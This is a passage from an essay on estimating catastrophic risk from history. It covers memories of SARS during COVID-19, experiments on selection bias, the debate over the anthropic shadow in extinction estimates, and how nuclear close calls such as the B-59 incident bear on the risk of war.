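Two coronavirus epidemics provide a test with dangers that are much more alike. SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, spread from southern China in late 2002 and killed 774 people in the following months. When a related virus broke out in Wuhan at the end of 2019, some countries had experience of SARS and others had almost none.

Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared Google searches for "coronavirus" in 178 countries and territories between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most had no confirmed COVID-19 cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the average was about 9, searches were 11 to 13 points higher in places that had recorded SARS cases in 2003 than in those that hadn't, and 17 to 19 points higher in places with SARS deaths than in those without. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for each place's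 wealth, population, trade with China and current COVID-19 cases.

Searching for a disease shows interest or worry, but not how dangerous people thought the disease was. Interviews give some idea of that. In *Communication Mechanisms and Implications of the COVID-19 Risk Event*, a woman in Beijing says she thought of SARS as soon as she heard about suspected cases in Wuhan, and bought masks. Chinese-Canadians interviewed for *Cultural contexts during a pandemic* also described taking precautions early because of SARS. Some criticised Canadian officials for doing less than the authorities had done in 2003, for example by handing travellers a pamphlet without checking their temperature.

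Governments with experience of SARS also reacted more strongly as cases rose. The results imply that when COVID-19 cases grew about 2.7-fold, the chance that a government would close all schools on a given day rose about 1.8-fold in countries without SARS deaths and about 3.8-fold in countries with them. Ru and colleagues found a similar pattern for closing workplaces, cancelling public events and restricting travel. However, a government that reacted more strongly to rising cases did not necessarily act earlier, because it could have done little while cases were few and then acted very quickly.

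SARS left behind new institutions as well as memories. Canada and Hong Kong both set up new public health agencies after the epidemic, and an agency can follow its plans even if none of its staff remember the reasons for them. The St. Louis Fed's *Learning from Experience* (2020) reports that countries affected by SARS also seem to have been quicker to test for COVID-19, which requires laboratories as well as concern about the disease. New agencies are a less likely explanation for the searches, since the public made most of them, but heavier news coverage in those countries could have prompted people to search.

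Even if memories of SARS explain all of this, people may have carried over only a belief about coronaviruses. SARS was a good *reference class* for COVID-19, meaning a group of past cases that someone uses to set a starting probability for a new one. The two viruses are closely related and spread in similar ways, so people who became alarmed early were reasoning well. They would have much less evidence for judging a danger that didn't closely resemble any past disaster.

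SARS may also have changed what people thought about official warnings. An architect in Wuhan told the interviewers that he had checked reports of the new disease with friends who worked in a hospital and then passed them on, as he had during SARS. He thought an official announcement would come too late. This is only one man's account, but it suggests how people might carry distrust of official information from one epidemic to another.

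A better test would use warnings about a different kind of disease, such as Ebola. If SARS taught people to take all health warnings more seriously, places that had experienced it should have reacted more strongly to Ebola in 2014 than other places. There should be little difference if people learned only about coronaviruses.

### A pandemic milder than people feared

The 2009 influenza pandemic, often called swine flu, reached 214 countries and caused 18,449 recorded deaths, far fewer than many experts had feared. In Live Science's *How does the COVID-19 pandemic compare to the last pandemic?*, the public health researcher Steffanie Strathdee says that swine flu "should have been a wake-up call", but people could as easily have concluded that health officials exaggerate.

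*Who Takes Precautionary Action in the Face of the New H1N1 Influenza?* followed a group of people during the 2009 pandemic and found that they came to see infection as more likely but less severe. That was sensible for a flu that was spreading widely and proving mild. The study does not show whether the same people took the first reports of COVID-19 less seriously eleven years later.

Governments acted faster and imposed much heavier restrictions in early 2020 than they had during the 2009 flu pandemic, as LSE (2020) pointed out that March. This counts against the idea that the mildness of the 2009 pandemic had left officials unwilling to act. But COVID-19 already looked far more dangerous, with more than 4,600 deaths among about 125,000 known cases, and governments might have acted even sooner if they had not experienced the earlier pandemic.

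The 2009 pandemic is harder to study than SARS because it reached almost every country, leaving no obvious group without experience of it. Researchers could instead compare places where officials gave very alarming warnings in 2009 with places where officials were more restrained. They would need records of what people believed in 2009, because someone who doubted the warnings about COVID-19 in 2020 might also remember the 2009 warnings as more exaggerated than they were.

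## Does our own survival hide how dangerous the past was?

Survivors' stories can make a danger look milder than it was, but counting the dead can correct this survivorship bias. Some philosophers and scientists think humanity's own survival creates a similar bias that can't be corrected this way. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the dead, so our safe-looking past might only mean that we were lucky.

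### Do people allow for missing cases?

Even when people know that some cases are missing, they often reason as if they had seen them all. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people in Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them at least three more numbers, on the same side of 100 as their guess where possible. Someone who guessed "above" saw every remaining number over 100, and saw lower ones only if there were fewer than three high ones. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

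In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, which makes them 70 on average, so the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. The visible numbers alone average 130. These participants' average answer was 119, about halfway between 110 and 130. A comparison group, which saw a 70 in place of each missing number, gave an average answer of 110.

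Over eight rounds with missing numbers, people's estimates fell on average about 40% to 60% of the way from the right answer to the naive one. This average partly reflects a mix of extremes, since many participants usually either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them. Feedback on six earlier rounds made no detectable difference. But an on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers roughly halved the error, which suggests that many people had not thought of them at all. People made larger errors when the arithmetic was harder, even if the missing numbers were just as easy to work out.

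Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, tested a more familiar kind of selection. In an online experiment, some participants saw the names of college graduates who had co-founded Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp, while others saw co-founders of the same companies who had dropped out of college. Participants then bet on which of two unnamed people, a graduate or a dropout, had founded a billion-dollar company, and received a $1 bonus if they picked a successful founder.

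Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. All 1,317 people in the analysis had shown in their answers to questions that they understood the set-up. Those who saw examples had acknowledged that the researchers chose those examples based on the founders' education, and everyone knew that the founders in the bet would come from a representative list.

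Seeing five examples changed people's beliefs substantially, even though everyone knew the examples were one-sided. On a scale from −100 (certain that the dropout was the better bet) to 100 (certain that the graduate was), people who had seen graduates averaged 45 and those who had seen dropouts averaged −21. The bets alone can exaggerate a change of mind, because someone who is almost undecided needs only a slight push to switch sides.

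People may make larger errors when they learn from others who choose carefully. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) studied an investment game in which players could learn from the results of others' investments. Players largely failed to allow for selection, and the error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors turn down more bad projects, so the projects they fund make investing look safer than it is for someone less skilled.

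### A formula for the missing catastrophes

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gives us a false sense of security about events that could wipe it out. However often such events happen, all observers will find themselves in places where they have not happened yet. Our survival therefore does not rule out, they argued, that a catastrophe sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years and Earth has simply been extremely lucky.

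Tegmark and Bostrom were describing an *observation selection effect*, a limit on what can be observed that comes from the conditions needed for an observer to exist. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the past catastrophes that nobody could find in the record because nobody would be left to look, and proposed a way to calculate how much these missing catastrophes distort the record.

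Suppose there are 2,000 inhabited planets, each with a 1 in 2 chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given million years, and that observers survive only one eruption in ten. About 1,000 planets have no eruption. Of the 1,000 that have one, 100 still have observers afterward. That leaves 1,100 planets with observers, and 100 of them, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their record. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

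In general, let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* the chance that observers survive it. The share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

When *P* is 0.5, the gap between the true chance and the record of the survivors depends on *Q* as follows.

| Chance that observers survive the catastrophe | Share of surviving planets with one in their past | True chance divided by that share |
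| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |

The gap is therefore large only for catastrophes that usually kill everybody. An event that observers survive nine times in ten leaves nearly all its traces for someone to find. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, all observers will find that it has never happened. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

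They thought that the shadow could affect estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, because scientists have estimated these dangers largely from traces on Earth. For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because the impact would have killed our ancestors. But astronomers can count the asteroids now orbiting near Earth, and that count does not depend on which ones have already hit us.

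Selection can also make catastrophes look more common than they are. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that humans would probably not exist if the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago had been much larger or much smaller. A larger one might have destroyed too much life, while a smaller one might have spared the dinosaurs. If observers on other planets also needed a moderate catastrophe to evolve, they would find more such catastrophes in their planet's past than an average planet has.

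### How dangerous is nature?

Tegmark and Bostrom, who raised the problem, also looked for evidence that avoids it. If stray particles could turn planets into black holes, they could presumably do so to Earth's neighbours. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years. If another planet had collapsed, we would probably still be here to notice, unless its collapse had also destroyed Earth.

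Tegmark and Bostrom needed a different argument for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. At that speed, it would destroy us before we could observe its effects elsewhere. They instead used the fact that Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, because few regions of space would last long enough for a late planet to produce observers. They calculated with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once every billion years in any one place.

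This result also limits the risk from particle accelerators, which some people feared might set off such a disaster. Physicists had estimated that natural collisions would trigger one at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Combining that estimate with this result gives an annual risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated an upper limit on the yearly risk of human extinction from all natural causes combined. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that rate humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century, a rate that would have given humans a 10% chance of lasting that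 long. Using the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* emerged lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. Like other upper limits based on a record with no events, these are higher than a best estimate would be.

An observation selection effect could make these limits too low. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science. If so, any humans able to date fossils would find that their species had survived for a long time, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this effect with several models of how a species becomes able to study its own history.

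In the simplest model, this ability can arise by chance at any time. Even when it was expected to take far longer than 200,000 years, the probable limit rose only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, because a very dangerous world would leave only observers who had developed unusually early. If natural disasters wiped out a species like ours every 1,000 years on average, the few who lived to study fossils would mostly have done so within the first few thousand years, so they would see a much shorter past than we do.

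The correction matters much more if early observers were practically impossible. Suppose humans always took almost exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Every human scientist would then look back on about 200,000 years of survival, however unlikely humans were to last that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before this behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

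Other species provide a check that depends less on our own luck, because we can study them whether or not they survived. The researchers cite estimates of the typical extinction rate for mammals, and even the highest, about 1 in 560,000 per species per year, is well below their upper limit for humans. Mass extinctions have also been much rarer than that limit, at about 18 in 541 million years. The largest volcanic eruption of the last 2 million years took place only 74,000 years ago, but archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. If humanity can usually survive huge eruptions, our survival hides few of them from the record.

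These limits do not apply to dangers that our ancestors did not face. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and artificial general intelligence, and suspect that human-made dangers are now greater than natural ones. A long record of surviving asteroids can support that comparison, but we cannot use it to estimate how large the new dangers are.

### Why the missing catastrophes may not matter

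Thomas argues that nobody needed to correct these estimates for the anthropic shadow. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. The formula of Ćirković and colleagues correctly describes what survivors find on average when the true chance is known. But survivors don't know the true chance and have to estimate it from what they have found.

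Jack, a hypothetical observer, lives on a planet like those in the eruption example and knows that observers survive only one eruption in ten. He looks back over 11 periods of a million years each and finds one eruption. The ordinary estimate is a chance of about 1 in 11 per period, but the formula seems to imply that the real chance is 1 in 2. He can decide between these figures by comparing how likely everything he knows would be under each.

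| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Which chance this favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observers survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| They survive and there was exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |
| A coin with this chance of heads lands heads once in 11 tosses | 0.54% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

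Jack's survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare, because if they were frequent, he would almost certainly not be there to look. Given that he survived, finding even one eruption suggests that they are more common than the record makes them seem. Someone who considers only the eruption will think the record is badly misleading. When Jack considers both his survival and the eruption, he reaches the same odds as someone who tossed a coin 11 times and saw one head.

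Each probability for Jack is one-tenth of the corresponding probability for the coin, because the single eruption had a 1 in 10 chance of sparing his ancestors, however common eruptions are. This factor is the same under both hypotheses, so Jack's evidence favours one over the other exactly as much as the coin tosses do. With only 11 periods, he should still be unsure of the exact chance of an eruption, just as we can judge a coin's bias only roughly from 11 tosses. With a longer record, his estimate should settle close to the frequency he observes.

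Thomas thinks that defenders of the shadow commit *base-rate neglect*, the mistake a doctor makes by judging a patient from a test result alone and forgetting how common the disease is. Jack's survival should have made him think eruptions were rare before he looked for any, and the defenders neglect this information.

The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* supports Thomas here. Ćirković and colleagues consider *N* possible disasters, each with a chance *α* of happening and a chance *β* of killing everyone if it does. The chance that an observer exists and sees *k* disasters in the past is proportional to

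*α*^*k* (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *k*) × (1 − *β*)^*k*

The deadliness of the disasters appears only in the last factor, which does not contain *α*. Someone who knows how deadly the disasters are can therefore ignore that factor when estimating how common they are. The rest is the ordinary formula for estimating the bias of a coin.

### A coin, a dog and a Martian

Jack's situation might still seem different from a coin toss, because Jack would not exist if there had been a fatal eruption. Thomas turns the coin case into Jack's case through a series of small changes.

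Jacob is tossing a coin to find out how often it lands heads. His dog, Gemma, gets excited by the portrait on the coin and has a 90% chance of barking each time she sees heads. Suppose she never barks. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, her silence would have been evidence that there were few heads. But he has counted the heads himself, so he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence.

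Suppose that Jill, who lives on Mars, studies the history of eruptions on Earth. An eruption is like heads, and a fatal eruption is like a bark. Jill would still be alive if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so her own existence doesn't prevent her from discovering such a disaster. Thomas argues that she should estimate the chance of an eruption just as Jacob estimates the chance of heads.

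Jack and Jill can share everything they know about Earth and Mars. Their knowledge would then differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That difference has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

People are tempted by the opposite conclusion, that Jack has learned nothing about fatal eruptions, because his case seems similar to fishing with a net. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. She has learned almost nothing about how many smaller fish are in the pond, because they would have slipped through. Jack, similarly, could never have found a fatal eruption in his past.

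The cases differ because Sarah would normally have the same net whether or not the pond was full of small fish, whereas Jack would probably not be there if eruptions were common. They would be comparable if somebody who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it. The holes would then be good evidence that the pond had no small fish, even though Sarah could not have caught any.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to an event that nobody can survive. Jack knows that no such event has happened, and a long past without one is evidence that it is rare. His estimate of its probability may still be a little low, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row may underestimate the chance of heads. Any such error would come from his limited record, not from the fact that the event would have killed him.

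This would make the elaborate corrections in the earlier papers unnecessary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, then asked what further evidence the 200,000 years provided. Thomas replies that this survival is itself evidence of safety. If it is counted, the original limit holds even if humans needed almost exactly 200,000 years to become observers. For vacuum decay, Thomas uses the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang to conclude with 95% confidence that the average time between events is at least 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's more cautious method gave 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

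### Can people treat their own existence as evidence?

The strongest objection to Thomas concerns the step from Jacob to Jill. Gemma's barking does not affect how many people ever live, but a fatal eruption does. Some philosophers think this difference changes how people should reason about their place in the world.

Suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is, and thinks the world is equally likely to contain 10 people or 100. If he learns that he is Jacob, he should favour the smaller world by 10 to 1, because he had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob there and only a 1 in 100 chance in the larger one. If a coin toss determines how many people will live, learning his name could therefore change what he believes about the coin. Thomas rejects this and says people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations. Otherwise, nobody could reason about a coin without first working out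 how many people would exist because of it. Thomas expects this view to be controversial.

Two rival rules are common in this debate. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group they belong to. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers. If one theory implies ten times as many observers as another, they should multiply the odds of the first theory against the second by ten.

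The choice of rule matters most if there are many inhabited planets. Suppose there are a huge number, all with the same unknown chance of an eruption and the same constant population until they die out. Some will last 11 periods, so someone will be in Jack's position, whether the chance is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. The table shows what Jack should conclude if he began by thinking the two chances equally likely.

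| How Jack reasons | What his survival shows | What he concludes after counting the eruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-sampling, from observers on planets of the same age | Nothing | 1 in 2 is more likely, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, from all observers who ever live | Favours 1 in 11 by 31 to 1 | 1 in 11 is more likely, by 7.8 to 1 |
| Self-indication | Favours 1 in 11 by 281 to 1 | 1 in 11 is more likely, by 72 to 1 |

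The shadow returns in full only if Jack compares himself with observers on planets of the same age. They have all survived, so his own survival is no evidence about the risk of eruptions. If he includes everyone who ever lives, his survival is again evidence that eruptions are unlikely, though weaker than Thomas thinks it should be. It is weaker because many more people live in later periods if eruptions are unlikely, which makes it less typical to live as early as Jack does. This is a version of the *doomsday argument*, which holds that we are unlikely to be among the very first humans, so humanity's future is probably short. The self-indication assumption cancels that effect and gives the same answer as the coin.

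Before Thomas, Toby Crisford reached a similar conclusion in the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Crisford found that the shadow requires many inhabited planets and a very narrow group of observers to compare ourselves with. Outside a simplified example, it is unclear how to define this group. It could be aliens whose planets are also 4.5 billion years old, or those who have had language for as long as we have. Crisford also points out that Bostrom, who helped propose the shadow, rejected the doomsday argument because it depended too heavily on which group people chose.

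Someone might avoid choosing a group by saying that their own existence is never surprising, since they could not have observed anything else. Crisford tests this idea with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence of which gun the player picked, there is no reason to prefer either gun for the next round. But keeping the same gun gives a player about a 1 in 2 chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

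Jonas Moss defended the idea in the comments on Crisford's post but later agreed that it seemed incoherent. Another post, *Anthropically Blind*, similarly calls the anthropic shadow "reflectively inconsistent", meaning that people who planned ahead would not choose to reason this way.

### The best case for the shadow

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can point out that scientists already allow for a similar selection effect. Earth is at a comfortable distance from the Sun, but nobody concludes from this that most planets are at a comfortable distance from their stars. There are so many planets that some were bound to be, and living things could only appear on one of those. Defenders could argue that Earth's quiet history should be treated as a selection effect too, just as its mild temperature is.

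One answer is that our survival can be good evidence that Earth is safe, even though it is poor evidence that most planets are. Similarly, astronomers who discount Earth's temperature as evidence about other planets don't doubt that Earth itself is comfortable.

This answer works best for dangers that vary between planets. Suppose half of all planets have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period and half have a 1 in 11 chance. Among planets where observers last 11 periods, the safer kind outnumber the others by 281 to 1. So even someone who considers only observers on planets of the same age should think they probably live on a safer planet. Eruptions and asteroid impacts depend on local conditions, so the shadow should be weaker for them than *Anthropic Shadow* suggests.

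The case for the shadow is stronger for vacuum decay. If vacuum decay is possible, its rate presumably follows from laws of physics that hold everywhere, so no planet is safer than another. Someone who prefers the self-sampling assumption with a narrow group of observers can therefore consistently believe in the shadow. But even after allowing for it, Tegmark and Bostrom estimate that the risk is below about one in a billion a year.

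Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that accounting for the anthropic shadow would shorten the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves at least millions of years. Turchin worries more that our survival may hide a long-overdue natural catastrophe that a small human action could trigger. For example, greenhouse gases might set off runaway warming more easily than scientists expect.

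This fear depends on treating Earth's long habitable past as luck. If Thomas is right, that past is evidence that the climate is fairly stable, at least under conditions it has already been through. It is weaker evidence about the new conditions humans are creating. Turchin wrote *A Pin and a Balloon* two years before Thomas's paper, so it does not respond to Thomas's argument.

Thomas has the stronger argument about how to estimate natural dangers to our own planet. The question is less settled for a danger that is the same everywhere, because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Scientists can often avoid this dispute by using evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as asteroid counts and the fossils of other species. This evidence is useful even if our survival does not hide past dangers, because it adds to a limited record.

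### One survivor among many

Jack had to rely on his own planet's history because he could not see other planets. Someone who survives a danger that many other people faced can judge the danger better by finding out what happened to the others.

Suppose 1,000 climbers start using a mountain route that kills one climber in four on every trip. After ten trips, about 56 will still be alive. A magazine interviews one of these survivors, who says the route is safer than people think. The magazine chose her because she had survived, so her story is almost no evidence that the route is safe. Her ten safe trips may still impress readers, since she had only a 5.6% chance of surviving them all.

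A reader whose sister made ten safe trips has better evidence, because the reader would have known about those trips even if one had killed her sister. But ten trips is still a small sample. The 1,000 climbers made about 3,775 trips in total, and 944 of the climbers died. Anyone who knows those figures should put the average risk at about 25% a trip, whether or not their own sister survived.

The climber in the magazine may believe she survived because she is better than the others. She could be right, because the most skilled climbers tend to survive a dangerous route. If so, the death rate should have fallen with each trip as the less skilled climbers died, although practice could also have lowered it. If it was still about one in four on the tenth trip, she has no good reason to expect better odds on her eleventh.

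## What do the nuclear close calls show about risk?

Unlike the climber, who can compare herself with 999 others, we can't look up what happened to other worlds that built nuclear weapons. In our world, there has been no nuclear attack in the more than 80 years since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. For much of that time, officials and scholars feared a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Historians have since read the archives and interviewed people on both sides, which makes this the best-documented case of experts judging a catastrophe that did not come. They have found dozens of incidents that people call close calls, but they disagree about how many came close to causing a war.

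### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016) suggests in *The Danger of False Peril* that this estimate may have been too pessimistic.

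Kennedy did not know some of the most dangerous facts. Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Early in the crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured invading Cuba, where Soviet forces had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, later said that invading troops "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire". But the use of these weapons was not certain, since one Soviet commander, Beloborodov, said of using them that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war".

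The best-known incident of the crisis took place on the night of 27 October, when the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired their cannons nearby. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

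The evidence for this story is mostly second-hand. None of the men who said that Savitsky called for the torpedo had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had, but in his only public account, in 1997, he avoided the question of the nuclear weapon and said instead that if a captain had dived at once, he would have believed he was at war. According to other accounts, the submarine never came close to firing.

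### Moscow, September 1983

In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because ground radar showed nothing and a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Russia Matters, a website on Russia and American policy, reports that a satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Programmers then rewrote the software to filter out such signals.

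The popular claim that Petrov saved the world may be wrong. The computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command, and at least three more command centres would have assessed this one. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. If Soviet leaders had followed that plan, then even if everyone had believed the false alarm, they would only have put their forces on a war footing and waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything.

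Others are less sure that either country would have waited. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that both could launch before the first warhead landed, but acknowledge that analysts dispute whether and when either would have done so.

The B-59 incident probably came closer to disaster than the 1983 false alarm, if the second-hand accounts are right, because fewer other things would have had to go wrong. In 1983 several headquarters would have had to accept the satellite's false warning, and the political leaders would then have had to abandon their usual plan. On B-59 the crew only had to carry out their captain's order, although a war would still have depended on how Washington responded.

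### Safeguards or luck?

Reviews of the nuclear close calls reach opposite conclusions. In *On the brink*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful. Tertrais described the incidents as ranging from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol or political guidance.

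Part of the disagreement is about what counts as luck. Arkhipov was a safeguard, since navies put experienced officers on submarines to exercise judgment. His presence on that submarine was also lucky, because he was the brigade's chief of staff and could have sailed on another one. An estimate of future risk depends on how often the same thing would work again. The safeguard was good if 99 in 100 officers would have calmed Savitsky, but the crew was very lucky if only half would have.

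The nuclear close calls don't show how reliable the safeguards against war are, because something prevented war in every one of them. Historians who look for a cautious officer or a timely radar reading will keep finding one, whether such safeguards work 99% of the time or only 80%. It would be more informative to know how similar safeguards performed in exercises, or how officers behaved in lower-stakes incidents where some mistakes went uncorrected.

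The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks experts tend to ignore luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas argues that people fail to learn from nuclear crises and become overconfident that leaders can control them. The main case is France, where this overconfidence is particularly strong. Pelopidas also challenges the common assumption that the mere presence of nuclear weapons frightens leaders into caution. If fear does not come automatically, a leader who has never felt it may take risks that Kennedy and Khrushchev backed away from. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), Pelopidas adds that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck, while scholars have not accounted for it.

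Someone who credits every safe ending to good control will count the B-59 incident as a success for the system. This resembles the mistake of the people who rated a lucky project manager as highly as a successful one. Pelopidas's argument shows that confidence in control can be unjustified, but not how large a part luck played. It would also be a mistake to credit every safe ending to luck.

### The case that the dangers were overstated

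The political scientist John Mueller thinks the experts were too frightened. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), he argues that nuclear weapons have had little effect on history and are out of reach for terrorists. In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), an essay in Foreign Affairs, he lists disasters people feared, including surprise attacks, accidental wars and nuclear terrorism, and points out that none has happened. He concludes that people must have exaggerated the risks, unless we are "the luckiest people in history".

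The historian Gerard DeGroot, who reviewed the earlier book in *Dismissing Doomsday*, recalls a student who put the point more bluntly. Asked when the world had come closest to nuclear war, the student said never, because no nation would be stupid enough to use the weapons. If the student was right, most of the close calls had almost no chance of ending in war.

Mueller's list is stronger evidence than a single failed prediction, because the feared disasters could have come about in different ways. But the failed predictions are not fully independent, since better relations between Washington and Moscow would have made several of these disasters less likely. Some warnings also led to precautions, as with Y2K. And the choice Mueller offers leaves out the possibility that the risk was serious and people were only moderately lucky. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, which is also sceptical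 of nuclear alarm, admits that we don't really know why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

### From close calls to a yearly risk

The yearly risk of war from close calls is the number of close calls per year multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. Suppose there have been 20 in 80 years, or one every four years, all equally dangerous and independent of each other. (The figure of 20 is only an illustration.)

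| | If each has a 1% chance of escalating | If each has a 10% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly risk of war | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Chance of surviving all 20 | 82% | 12% |
| Chance of war in the next 25, or about a century | 22% | 93% |

Survival is about 7 times as likely if the lower figure is correct as if the higher one is, so Mueller is right that it should reassure people. But even if the higher figure is correct, surviving took only about as much luck as tossing three heads in a row, which is far from the best luck in history. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a 13% chance. They would then put the chance of war in the next century at 31%, with more than a third of that coming from the higher figure.

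Finding more close calls in the archives does not necessarily make the world look much more dangerous. Suppose someone has no idea how close each incident came to escalating and uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of escalation. If there were 20 close calls in 80 years and all ended safely, the chance that the next one escalates is 1 in 22, which makes the yearly risk 1.1%. If historians then discover 40 more from the same period that also ended safely, close calls have been three times as common, but the chance that the next one escalates falls to 1 in 62. The yearly risk is now 1.2%, the same as the rule gives for 80 years without escalation if close calls are ignored.

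A list of close calls adds little to an estimate of risk without separate evidence of how close each one came to nuclear war. One serious incident can matter more than all the others combined. If the Cuban crisis had a 1 in 3 chance of ending in nuclear war and 19 other incidents had a 1 in 1,000 chance each, the average yearly risk was 0.44%. If the Cuban crisis had only a 1 in 100 chance, the average was 0.04%. Kennedy's estimate of the odds would support something like the higher figure, but it was for war with the Soviet Union, which might not have gone nuclear.

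Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge before falling. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that such near misses are useful evidence, and gives the supersonic airliner Concorde as an example. It had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. Before then, its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire or crash.

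Nuclear analysts have much less evidence. Hellman suggests about a 25% chance that B-59 would have used its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. This estimate is little more than a guess from a single disputed incident. Hellman also proposes using war games that ended in nuclear war as evidence, but players may take risks that they would not take with real cities.

### Why the published estimates are so wide

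In 2008 Hellman estimated the risk of a full-scale war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out the calculation:

yearly risk = 0.06 × 0.33 × *P*₂ × *P*₃

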